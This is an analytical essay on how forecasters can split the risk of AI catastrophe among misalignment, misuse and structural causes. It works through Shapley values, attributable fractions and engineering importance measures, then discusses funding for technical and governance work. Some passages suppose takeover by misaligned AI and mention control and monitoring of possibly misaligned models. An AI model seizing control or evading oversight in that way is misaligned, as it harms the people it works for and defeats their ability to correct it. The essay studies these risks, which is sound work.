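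### Separate categories for joint causes

The forecaster can also give joint catastrophes their own categories instead of dividing them among the causes. The example then has five categories: misalignment only (10 per cent), misuse only (15), structural causes only (20), misalignment with a race (30) and misuse with a race (25).

These shares add up to 100 per cent. A cause's attributable fraction is the sum of the categories that contain it, so the fraction for misalignment is 10 + 30, or 40 per cent. The categories also show how much the causes depend on each other. Three-quarters of the catastrophes that involve misalignment also need a race, so ending the race would remove most of the danger from misalignment even if no system's goals improved.

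In *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways* (2018), Chen and Lee developed a version of this method for epidemiology. They used example data on 16,500 people, in which an exposure could cause a disease directly, through an intermediate condition, or by combining with that condition. They estimated the share of cases that followed each of six pathways. Blocking any step of a pathway blocks the whole pathway, so they could find the effect of an intervention by adding up the shares of the pathways it would block. Removing the exposure would block four pathways, with shares of 22.8, 2.2, 27.8 and 10.0 per cent, and so prevent 62.8 per cent of cases.

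Their pathways also separate two situations that the phrase "misalignment and a race" could describe. A race might cause the misalignment by leading a developer to train a system carelessly. Or the system might have had the same fault anyway, and the race only led the developer to release it before finding the fault. For legal liability, Chen and Lee assign full responsibility to an exposure that produced the intermediate condition, but only half to one that combined with a condition that arose independently.

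In the example, the race only speeds up the release, so this rule would credit it with half of each joint catastrophe and give structural causes 9.5 of the 20, or 47.5 per cent. If the race had produced the fault in the six misalignment cases, structural causes would get 12.5 of the 20, or 62.5 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs a fairly detailed account of each pathway before applying the rule.

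The main drawback of separate categories is that their number grows quickly as causes are added. Three causes can combine in a manageable seven ways, but the 24 risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues could combine in nearly 17 million. Cases of redundancy need further categories, which Chen and Lee avoid by assuming that two pathways are never completed at the same moment. A reader who wants a single figure for misalignment also won't find it in five numbers.

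### Removing causes one at a time

A forecaster can get a single figure for each cause by removing the causes one after another and counting the catastrophes that each removal prevents. The table shows the results for every possible order.

| Order of removal | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, structural | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Misuse, misalignment, structural | 8 | 8 | 4 |
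| Misalignment, structural, misuse | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Misuse, structural, misalignment | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Structural, misalignment, misuse | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Structural, misuse, misalignment | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5.5** | **9.5** |

Every row adds up to 20, because removing all three causes averts every catastrophe. Removing structural causes last gives the same numbers as sorting by trigger, and removing them first gives the same numbers as sorting by background condition. So, in effect, each of those sorting rules assumes an order of removal.

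Epidemiologists call the shares found by removing risk factors in one particular order sequential attributable fractions. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, object that the order may be arbitrary, since many risk factors for a condition such as heart disease occur at the same time. In 1995, Eide and Gefeller had proposed averaging over all the orders to get an average attributable fraction. They applied it to a survey of 4,270 people in Hordaland, Norway, to divide cases of chronic cough among smoking, gas or dust at work, and living in a town or the countryside.

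In the example, the averages in the last row give misalignment 25 per cent of the risk, misuse 27.5 and structural causes 47.5. These are also the Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. For cause i out of n causes, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

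where S runs through every set of causes that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of causes in the set, and v(S) is the number of catastrophes when only those causes are present. For misalignment, there are four such sets. Adding misalignment to a world with no causes, or with misuse only, produces two more catastrophes. Adding it to a world with structural causes, or with structural causes and misuse, produces eight more. With the weights, the sum is 2/3 + 2/6 + 8/6 + 8/3 = 5.

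The case for the Shapley value is that no other method satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) sets out:

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole.
2. Dummy: a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing.
3. Symmetry: two causes that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.
4. Additivity: when two problems are combined, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the separate problems.

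The axioms also make the calculation much quicker. Additivity lets a forecaster divide one catastrophe at a time and add up the results. In a catastrophe that needs both misalignment and a race, misuse makes no difference, so it gets nothing. Removing either misalignment or the race would avert the catastrophe, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and each gets half by efficiency. Misalignment gets the two catastrophes it causes alone and half of the six that also need a race, for a total of five.

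Most people would readily accept efficiency and the dummy axiom. Symmetry is more questionable, because it gives two causes equal shares whenever they add the same risk to every combination of the other causes, and ignores any other reason for treating them differently. A court might want to hold a reckless company more responsible than an unlucky one, and a historian might care which cause came first.

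Researchers in several fields have arrived at this method. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that two existing ways of dividing a change in a climate model among several factors both equal the Shapley value. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of an extreme event, measured against a safe baseline, among the actions of many interacting agents. This agreement shows that the method is convenient and mathematically natural, but not that it measures something in the world. According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, researchers who compared average and sequential fractions found the average fractions the most plausible, but no statistical test can decide between the methods.

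The shares are also easy to mistake for the proportion of catastrophes that removing each cause would avert. Misalignment's Shapley value is 25 per cent, but removing misalignment would avert 40 per cent of the catastrophes. With redundancy, the Shapley value instead overstates the effect of removing a cause. In the earlier example where either misalignment or misuse would have been enough in ten of the 20 catastrophes, each cause gets a Shapley share of 50 per cent, although removing it would avert only 25 per cent. The Shapley value doesn't distinguish interaction from redundancy because it splits both kinds of case equally.

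### Counting one cause as two

A more serious weakness is that the shares depend on how many causes the forecaster lists. Suppose the forecaster splits the race into two causes, competition between companies and rivalry between their governments, and decides that each joint catastrophe needs both. Each joint catastrophe then has three necessary causes, and each cause gets a third of it, so two thirds of it counts as structural. If the four purely structural catastrophes stay structural, the structural share rises from 47.5 per cent to (4 + 2/3 × 11) / 20, or 56.7 per cent.

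| How the forecaster describes the race | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 25 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Two causes, both needed | 20 | 23.3 | 56.7 |
| Two causes, either enough | 30 | 31.7 | 38.3 |

The last row is for a forecaster who thinks that either kind of competition alone would have led to the hasty release. Misalignment or misuse then gets two-thirds of each joint catastrophe, because the catastrophe requires it but requires only one of the two kinds of competition. In all three rows, the same 20 futures end in catastrophe, and removing every structural cause would avert the same 15 of them.

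Dividing the race into more and more necessary causes would push the structural share towards 75 per cent. Someone who wanted a high share for misalignment could divide that in the same way, for instance by listing the system's bad goals and the failure of the tests that should have detected them as separate causes. This resembles partition dependence, except that it affects the arithmetic as well as people's judgment.

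*Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) describes a fix, based on earlier work by the economist Faruk Gul. The method treats each group of factors as a single unit and divides the total among these units, using versions of the same four axioms. If the two kinds of competition are put in one structural group, that group's share returns to 47.5 per cent. But the forecaster still has to choose the groups. "Structural causes" is a broad group, and someone who separated the race from the conditions that lead to war would get different shares.

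Large numbers of causes also make the calculation impractical. Ten causes can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders. Ferguson and colleagues point out that the risk at each step depends only on which causes have already been removed, not on their order, which reduces the work to 1,024 combinations. For longer lists, they average over a random sample of orders. These shortcuts help when a computer can calculate each risk from a fitted statistical model of a disease, but a person who has to judge the risk of catastrophe in 1,024 hypothetical worlds will give up or start guessing.

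### Whether a cause was necessary or enough

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined two probabilities that describe how strongly a cause is connected to an outcome. The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

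Suppose a race between developers is under way in all 20 of the catastrophic futures. It was necessary in 11 of them, so its probability of necessity is 55 per cent. If misaligned systems are present only in the eight futures where they were necessary, their probability of necessity is 100 per cent. The probability of necessity covers only catastrophes in which the cause is present, so misalignment's higher figure doesn't make it the larger cause overall. Multiplying each probability by the fraction of catastrophes in which that cause is present gives the attributable fraction, which is 55 per cent for the race and 40 per cent for misalignment.

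The table of 20 catastrophes is not enough to calculate a probability of sufficiency, because that concerns the 80 futures that end safely. A forecaster would have to judge how many of those would have ended badly if, say, a race had begun. A simpler measure is how often each cause was enough without the other two in the catastrophes where it played a part: two out of eight for misalignment, three out of eight for misuse and four out of 15 for structural causes. Neither these fractions nor the probabilities of necessity need add up to 100 per cent, because they are not shares of a whole.

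Courts have to turn such probabilities into decisions about who pays. Luo and colleagues describe a common legal rule that links a disease to an exposure only if the exposure at least doubled the risk. If the exposure never prevents the disease and nothing else explains the difference in risk, its probability of necessity is then at least 50 per cent. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), a person exposed to asbestos at work and in the general environment had developed mesothelioma, a cancer. The workplace exposure had raised the risk by only about 18 per cent, a probability of necessity of about 15 per cent. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless held the workplace exposure fully responsible because it had materially increased the risk. The decision protects people who can't prove which exposure made them ill, but it would be a poor guide to how much disease workplace asbestos causes.

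The probability of necessity does not work well for redundant causes. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses a Dutch "fish doorbell" to illustrate how systems fail. Members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring when they see fish waiting at a lock, and an operator watches too. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator miss the fish. If all three failures happen at once, no single one of them was necessary.

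An alternative definition, which Pearl developed with Joseph Halpern, handles this case better. Its original form counts each of the three failures as an actual cause, because each belongs to a set of failures that would have been enough. However, the definition only determines whether something was a cause, not how large a share it deserves. Caltais and colleagues also found that two fault trees can have different actual causes even when they fail under exactly the same conditions, depending on which intermediate steps the analyst drew.

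### Dividing responsibility between smoking and asbestos

Luo and colleagues combine these ideas into a method for dividing responsibility between two causes. They start from Norwegian data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.12 per cent for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95 per cent for those exposed to smoking only, 0.67 per cent for asbestos only and 4.51 per cent for both.

A worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed cancer must belong to one of five types, assuming that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. The worker might have needed both exposures to fall ill, or might have fallen ill from either alone, only from smoking, only from asbestos, or without either. Nobody can observe which type a particular worker was. The data show only that between 67 and 79 per cent of such patients needed both exposures, and that at most 12 per cent would have fallen ill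 from either alone.

The method then applies a rule for dividing responsibility within each type. The simplest rule gives full responsibility to a sole cause and splits responsibility equally when both exposures played a part. On average, smoking gets 51.8 per cent, asbestos 45.6 and the patient's background risk the remaining 2.7. For two causes, this rule gives the same shares as the Shapley value.

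The answer is exact even though the mix of types is uncertain. If the four risks are fixed, each additional patient who would have fallen ill from either exposure alone must be matched by one more who needed both, and one fewer of each type that was sensitive to a single exposure. Under the equal-split rule, smoking gains two half cases and loses one whole case, so its total stays the same. Because the Shapley value doesn't distinguish interaction from redundancy, a forecaster can calculate it without knowing how common each is.

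With the same data and the same patient, other rules give very different answers, including about which exposure bears most of the responsibility. A rule that holds employers to a higher standard gives asbestos 56 to 57 per cent, while one that blames smokers more gives smoking 61 to 62 per cent. These results are ranges because the two rules don't make the uncertainty cancel out. A rule that assigns more to the patient's own vulnerability gives each exposure less than a third.

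The choice of rule matters this much because most of the cases are joint. Luo and colleagues also tried invented data in which asbestos alone carries a risk of 4 per cent, nearly as high as the risk from both exposures. Asbestos then got the largest share under every rule, including the one designed to blame smokers. A forecaster could likewise check which comparisons between causes of AI risk hold under every rule. In the example, misuse gets at least as large a share as misalignment under all the rules above, so that comparison is fairly reliable. The rank of structural causes depends on the method, since they come last when the forecaster sorts by trigger and first in the average over all orders.

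Luo and colleagues have solved the problem only for two causes. Adding a third raises the number of possible types of person, including those who never fall ill, from six to 20, and it is not yet clear what data would be enough. AI forecasters have no data on past catastrophes, so they would have to estimate the risks themselves. The method is still useful for eliciting those estimates, because forecasters need to give only the probability of the outcome with and without each cause, and don't have to judge each cause's share.

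### Importance measures from engineering

Engineers who analyse nuclear power stations or aircraft also need to know which faults matter most. They usually begin with a fault tree and find its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that would make the system fail. They then calculate importance measures, which rank the faults without dividing the total risk among them.

Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of failure rises as one fault becomes more likely. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, give a simple formula for independent faults:

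Birnbaum importance = P(failure if the fault occurs) − P(failure if it doesn't).

The sensitivity analysis in the AI Safety Camp's probability tree calculates the same kind of rate. Finding it in the example requires knowing how often each cause occurs, including in the safe futures. Suppose misalignment occurs in 10 of the 100 futures and misuse in 40, each independently of everything else. Removing either would avert eight catastrophes, so their attributable fractions are equal. But misalignment is much more dangerous when it occurs, with a Birnbaum importance of 8/10, or 0.8, compared with 8/40, or 0.2, for misuse.

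A fault's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how likely that fault is, so a forecaster might give a high importance to a kind of misalignment that will almost certainly never arise.

Fussell–Vesely importance takes frequency into account. It is the probability that, given a system failure, at least one minimal cut set containing the fault has occurred. If each row of the example counts as a cut set, the results are 40 per cent for misalignment, 40 per cent for misuse and 75 per cent for structural causes. These equal the attributable fractions because the example has no redundancy. In the other set of 20 catastrophes, either misalignment or misuse would have been enough on its own in ten, so each has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 75 per cent but an attributable fraction of only 25 per cent. Reporting both measures would show readers how much redundancy a forecaster expects.

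Gansch and colleagues compare Birnbaum importance with risk reduction worth, which is the total risk divided by the risk without the fault. Risk reduction worth is 20/12, or 1.67, for misalignment and for misuse, and 20/5, or 4, for structural causes. It can be calculated from the attributable fraction, and vice versa. Their own example uses realistic but invented data for a self-driving car with two sensors. Of four conditions that can make the car miss an object, heavy traffic came last by Birnbaum importance but joint first by risk reduction worth, because in their fault tree the two sensors could never fail together without it.

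The rankings changed again when Gansch and colleagues used a model in which the conditions could affect one another. Heavy traffic makes it more likely that something blocks the car's view, and a blocked view rose from third place to first by Birnbaum importance. These connections also mean that comparing cases with and without a condition may not show what removing it would do. In another of their examples, brighter images went with fewer missed objects, but only because of the weather. A designer who brightened the images because of that correlation would have raised the rate of missed objects from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. Forecasters could make the same mistake by comparing futures with and without a race, since the futures with a race may also have more capable AI.

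These measures have had little influence on estimates of AI risk so far. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend fault trees for AI and suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which scenarios to quantify and prevent first. Quantitative models tend to be narrower; *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for instance, covers a single kind of misuse. Nobody seems to have published a Birnbaum or Fussell–Vesely ranking of misalignment, misuse and structural causes.

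The closest existing proposal comes from a workshop of 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shapley values could help to check an AI risk model when there are no past catastrophes to test it against. The modeller would run the model with different people's estimates and check whether the causes stay in the same order of importance. A stable order would show that the model is consistent, but not that it is correct.

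Jackson and colleagues also explain that any such ranking would be unreliable at present because most AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related, and estimating all those relationships may add more uncertainty than it removes.

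### A procedure for forecasters

To publish a consistent split, a forecaster should start by fixing the outcome, the date and the level of precaution. They also have to explain what removing a cause means. For example, a world without an AI race could have an international treaty or a single company with no rivals, and the risk may be quite different in each.

Next, the forecaster states the sorting rule. Sorting by trigger is probably the easiest for readers to understand, because it describes the kind of catastrophe they would see. The rule needs a fourth category for catastrophes that involve none of the three causes, such as those from unintentional errors by AI systems, even if the forecaster assigns it a share of zero.

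Cases that involve more than one cause are harder to estimate directly. The forecaster can instead estimate the total risk that would remain if each combination of causes were removed. With three causes, this takes eight estimates, including one with no causes removed.

| Causes removed | Remaining risk (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Misalignment | 12 |
| Misuse | 12 |
| Structural causes | 5 |
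| Misalignment and misuse | 4 |
| Misalignment and structural causes | 3 |
| Misuse and structural causes | 2 |
| All three | 0 |

The joint cases follow by subtraction. Removing misalignment and structural causes separately lowers the risk by 8 and 15 points, a total of 23, but removing both together lowers it by only 17, so 6 points of risk depend on both causes. The same calculation gives 5 points for misuse and structural causes, and none for misalignment and misuse. Strictly, each figure is interaction minus redundancy, so a negative figure means redundancy is more common than interaction. A forecaster who expects much redundancy should estimate it separately.

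The eight estimates also make some mistakes easy to find. If no cause ever prevents a catastrophe, removing a cause can't raise the risk, so a forecaster who gave 5 per cent without structural causes and 6 per cent without structural causes or misalignment would have to revise one of the two estimates. If the last estimate, with all three causes removed, is above zero, that risk belongs in the fourth category. Asking for one risk at a time also avoids showing forecasters a list of options, which might pull their answers towards equal shares, though they may still adjust too little from their first answer.

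Groups can use the same questions. Touzet and colleagues recommend a formal method such as Delphi, training in estimating probabilities, and a panel with varied backgrounds. Jackson and colleagues warn that few people know both a particular danger and AI development well. An expert on biological weapons may know little about the effects of a race between AI companies, so it may help if the panel discusses the pathways before anyone gives a number.

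Finally, the forecaster reports the assigned shares and the attributable fractions side by side, all in per cent of the total risk.

| | Assigned share, by trigger | Part of that share that also needs a race | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Misuse | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Structural causes | 20 | – | 75 |
| **Sum** | **100** | **55** | **155** |

The Shapley values could go in another column for readers who want one set of shares that doesn't depend on the order of the causes, as long as the forecaster lists the causes used to calculate them. This forecaster sees a 20 per cent chance that AI kills more than 10 per cent of people by 2100. They expect misalignment to trigger two-fifths of those catastrophes, and think three-quarters of the misalignment catastrophes would not happen without a race.

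## What the shares imply for technical and governance work

Someone who learns that misalignment triggers 40 per cent of AI catastrophes may want to know what to fund. The options usually fall into two groups. Technical work is research and engineering that makes AI systems safer or harder to misuse. Governance work concerns the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI. A common way to choose between them goes roughly like this:

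1. Most of the total AI risk comes from misalignment.
2. Misalignment is a technical problem, so the remedy for it is technical work.
3. Effort should be in proportion to the risk it addresses.
4. Most effort should therefore be technical.

People who attribute most of the risk to misuse and structural causes can conclude that most effort should go to governance. The careers charity 80,000 Hours partly followed this reasoning in August 2024, when it moved governance above technical research in its ranking of careers. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives nine reasons for the change, one of which is that governance also addresses misuse and dangers such as permanent totalitarianism. It adds that these other risks could plausibly make up most of the bad outcomes, though this is "highly uncertain".

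The third premise has some official support. Saeri and colleagues summarise ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard, as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

But even if the first premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless each cause has one kind of remedy and effort should match each cause's share of the risk. The argument also assumes that technical and governance work don't affect each other.

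### Remedies for more than one cause

Misuse has many technical remedies. Shah and colleagues plan to monitor for users who seek dangerous capabilities, restrict the riskiest models to vetted users, protect the weights from theft and train models to refuse harmful requests. Their second line of defence against misalignment treats the model as an untrusted insider and also includes monitoring and access control. A developer can therefore have good reason to pay for monitoring without knowing whether misuse or misalignment is the larger risk.

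Misalignment also has governance remedies, such as a law that requires more testing or a treaty that gives developers time to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think misaligned superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a global ban on building it. The reviewer of their book who attributed only about a quarter of the risk to misalignment disagrees. He calls alignment research "hugely important" and urges readers to seek jobs in it. If a larger misalignment share favored technical work over governance, these recommendations would be reversed. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. The reviewer expects better alignment methods to work if ordinary training fails, while Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope in anything except a ban.

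Governance often depends on engineering too. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives the example of American export controls on AI chips. The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Political support was not the main obstacle, at least later on. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close another loophole, which let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud. Writing a rule that works requires an understanding of chips, and it is unclear whether to call this technical or governance work. 80,000 Hours concedes that the boundary is blurry.

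Some problems do seem to have mainly one kind of remedy. The experts in the Delphi study attributed the persistence of several risks to economies of scale in computing and to feedback between commercial and political power. Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards on AI models can't resolve these risks, which call for measures such as competition policy and labour protections. Technical work may still help. Shah and colleagues point out that methods for aligning a model to any chosen target would let regulators require models to follow loosely worded standards.

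### What one more unit of effort achieves

Even if every cause had only one kind of remedy, a funder with another million dollars would want to know how far it would lower the total risk. For a modest effort against one cause, this is roughly

risk averted = total risk × attributable fraction × proportion of the cause removed.

A cause's attributable fraction is the part of the risk that would disappear without that cause. How much of that risk a project would remove depends on how hard the problem is, how much others have already done and how good the project is. The cause's share of the risk doesn't measure any of these.

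In the example with 100 futures, the total risk is 20 per cent. Sorting by trigger assigns 40 per cent of that risk to misalignment, 40 per cent to misuse and 20 per cent to structural causes. Suppose a funder can spend the same money on either research that removes a quarter of all dangerous misalignment or diplomacy that prevents three in ten of the races between developers. The research averts 20 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 2 percentage points of risk. The race has an attributable fraction of 55 per cent, so the diplomacy averts 20 × 0.55 × 0.3, or 3.3 points. A funder who followed the shares would give misalignment twice as much as structural causes, even though the diplomacy would avert more risk.

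If the diplomacy could prevent only one race in ten, it would avert 1.1 points and the research would be the better choice, even though the shares would be the same.

### All the risk is misalignment, and governance still helps

Suppose the only possible catastrophe is a takeover by misaligned AI. Its probability is 20 per cent if developers race and 5 per cent if they don't, and there is a 50 per cent chance of a race. The total risk is then 12.5 per cent, and a forecaster who classifies catastrophes by what triggers them will assign all of it to misalignment.

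A governance step halves the chance of a race. A technical step halves the probability of takeover both with and without a race.

| Steps taken | Calculation | Total risk (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 | 12.5 |
| Governance | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5 | 8.75 |
| Technical | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Both | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2.5 | 4.4 |

The governance step averts 3.75 points, even though misalignment has a 100 per cent share. The technical step averts 6.25 points, so it is the better choice if the two cost the same. If the technical step costs more than about 1.7 times as much as the governance step, the governance step averts more risk per dollar.

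The two steps are also partial substitutes, so each makes the other less valuable. After the technical step, the governance step averts only 1.9 points instead of 3.75, because a race is less dangerous when the systems are safer. After the governance step, the technical step averts 4.4 points instead of 6.25. Together, the two steps avert 8.1 points, less than the 10-point sum of their separate gains.

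The better choice can therefore change as funders spend money. Suppose each step costs $100 million, but halving the takeover probabilities a second time would cost $300 million because researchers have already solved the easier problems. The first $100 million should go to technical work. The second halving would avert 3.1 points, or about 1 point per $100 million, while the governance step would now avert 1.9 points for $100 million. So the next $100 million should go to governance, even though every remaining catastrophe would still be a misalignment catastrophe.

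### When research helps only if developers use it

Technical and governance work can also make each other more valuable. Suppose an alignment method would reduce the probability of takeover from 20 to 4 per cent, but would make AI systems slower and more expensive. Developers with rivals won't use it unless rules require them to. If p is the probability that researchers find the method in time, and q is the probability that effective rules exist, independently of p, then

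total risk = 20 − 16pq.

With p at 50 per cent and q at 20 per cent, the risk is 18.4 per cent. Raising p by 10 percentage points averts 0.32 points of risk, and raising q by the same amount averts 0.8. If the chance of rules, q, were 80 per cent, the same progress in research would avert 1.28 points, four times as much. Neither research nor rules would achieve anything alone, because a method has to exist and be required. When equal increases in p and q cost the same, the next dollar should go to whichever is lower.

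In 2024, 80,000 Hours gave another reason for ranking governance first. Even if researchers made breakthroughs on misalignment, it argued, policies would probably have to ensure that developers used them consistently. It also thought that slowing AI development might be necessary to give researchers more time. In a paper on technical methods, Shah and colleagues call these methods "only half of the picture" because competition could lead developers to lower their safety standards.

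Which of the two examples is closer to reality probably depends on how alignment affects the product. If it makes a system better, companies will adopt alignment methods on their own, and good research will leave less for governance to do. If it makes a system slower or less capable, rules will be needed to get companies to use the research. Some methods are likely to be of each kind, so technical and governance work may be substitutes for one method and complements for another.

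Technical work on one cause can also increase the risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe such a trade-off between misalignment and misuse. They think catastrophic misuse of an AGI would be extremely hard, and in many cases perhaps impossible, if nobody had aligned it at all, though they acknowledge that this is speculative.

In the example with 100 futures, the alignment research averts two misalignment catastrophes. If it also made one more misuse catastrophe possible, it would lower the total risk by only 1 point. Security measures that kept the aligned system away from terrorists would then be worth more than before the research succeeded. A funder who looked at misalignment alone would count a 2-point reduction and miss both the added misuse risk and the greater value of security.

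### What researchers expect from more effort

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk at AI companies, research institutes and a large funder, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 20 per cent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30 per cent chance that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

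The gap suggests that many respondents expected some misalignment catastrophes that research alone would not prevent. One respondent gave 20 and 90 per cent, and explained that avoiding catastrophe required technical research but also major efforts of many other kinds. Another gave 26 and 66 per cent, for three reasons: developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always be less capable and so lose out to unsafe ones, or alignment might be impossible. Governance could help with all three, although if alignment is impossible, it would have to stop people from building such systems.

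A respondent who gave 15 and 30 per cent described the adoption problem almost exactly. They had assumed that the researchers would hand a blueprint to the AI's builders, who might ignore it. Their two answers would have been about the same if they had assumed that the researchers would build the system themselves.

The medians can't show that technical work would remove two-thirds of misalignment risk. The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, and the research question also covered problems other than misalignment. One respondent gave 10 per cent for too little research and only 5 per cent for AI systems that didn't do what was intended, because a massive research effort might also find ways to fix failures of coordination. The survey received only 44 answers, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

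The size of the effort matters even more. Bensinger told respondents to compare the actual future with one in which civilisation put a huge effort into technical safety, such as 10,000 top researchers working for 200 years before AGI arrives. Someone could think that this effort would remove most of the risk but that one more researcher today would make almost no difference. Another respondent pointed out that a world willing to make such an effort would probably also put much more into governance, so it is hard to credit research alone with the improvement.

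Paul Christiano's estimates have the same limitation. In the discussion of his 2023 guesses, he put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps 50 per cent with no policy effort to avoid it and 22 per cent with realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying the 50 per cent was for takeover by systems that humans build, with no effort of any kind to avoid it. His ordinary estimate for takeover by such systems was 15 per cent, so he expected all efforts together to reduce the risk by about 35 percentage points.

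That is a large benefit, but it doesn't show whether the next dollar should go to technical or governance work. Christiano found it hard to separate regulation from measures that companies take voluntarily, and doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea. He thought companies might solve the problem to make a good product. A commenter who disagreed put the chance of disaster above 95 per cent if governance is absent or mostly ineffective. This person thought nearly everything depends on governance for a technical reason, which was that building very powerful AI seemed somewhat easier than aligning it.

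The most recent evidence is from the Delphi study's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | No new precautions (per cent) | With precautions (per cent) | Proportion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6 | 7 | Nearly 60% |
| Misalignment | about 17 | 9 | Nearly half |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 | 12 | Over 40% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 | 12 | Over 40% |
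| Power centralisation | 18.0 | 11 | Nearly 40% |

In these answers, precautions reduce the risk from the race between developers by the largest proportion and the risk from power centralisation by the smallest. Both risks are wholly or partly structural, so a single share for structural causes would hide this difference. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

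Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the last column as a measure of how tractable each risk is. Experts may have thought that precautions would work better against some risks, or that useful precautions were already under way. The higher risks also had more room to fall. The study's design makes it impossible to separate these explanations. Comparing proportions instead of percentage points partly corrects for the different starting levels, but either of the other two explanations could still hold.

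The experts also didn't estimate what the precautions would cost. If a treaty to slow the race were ten times as expensive as better monitoring, its larger effect might not justify the price. The scenario combined action by companies with action by governments, and the answers don't show how much of each improvement the experts expected from technical work. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable different precautions are, which would help funders more than another ranking of the risks.

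### How funders and advisers choose

Funders usually justify their allocations by urgency, neglectedness and the quality of the opportunities, and seldom by a division of AI risk among causes. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). They rose because more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier, so a shortage of promising research directions was no longer the main obstacle and more money and people could achieve more. That reason would apply even if misalignment's share of the risk had stayed the same.

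The letter also describes a policy close to the calculation above. Coefficient has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. If one area offers more, money should move there until it no longer does. But the letter says Coefficient is now shifting some attention away from this approach. Many of its best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until its staff helped create them, and comparing existing uses for the next dollar would have missed these.

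It is fair to object to thinking only about small steps, because a new institute may achieve nothing until it has a director, a dozen researchers and several years of funding. A funder should therefore compare the risk that a whole project would avert with all the money and staff time it would need. Staff time may be especially scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few advisers can find and assess the projects. The post was written to recruit, which is an obvious reason to stress the shortage. If the claim is right, a funder should ask how much risk an hour of a grantmaker's time averts, as well as how much a dollar does.

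Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a broader total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and creating organisations). That total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which works on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Coefficient's biosecurity grants, some of which could reduce misuse risk, grew from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million in only part of 2026. Coefficient justifies the increases mainly on the grounds that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to grow. The post gives no comparable total for governance.

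The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, compares funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and it may count some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Many kinds of AI work |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Mostly advises large donors |
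| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety |
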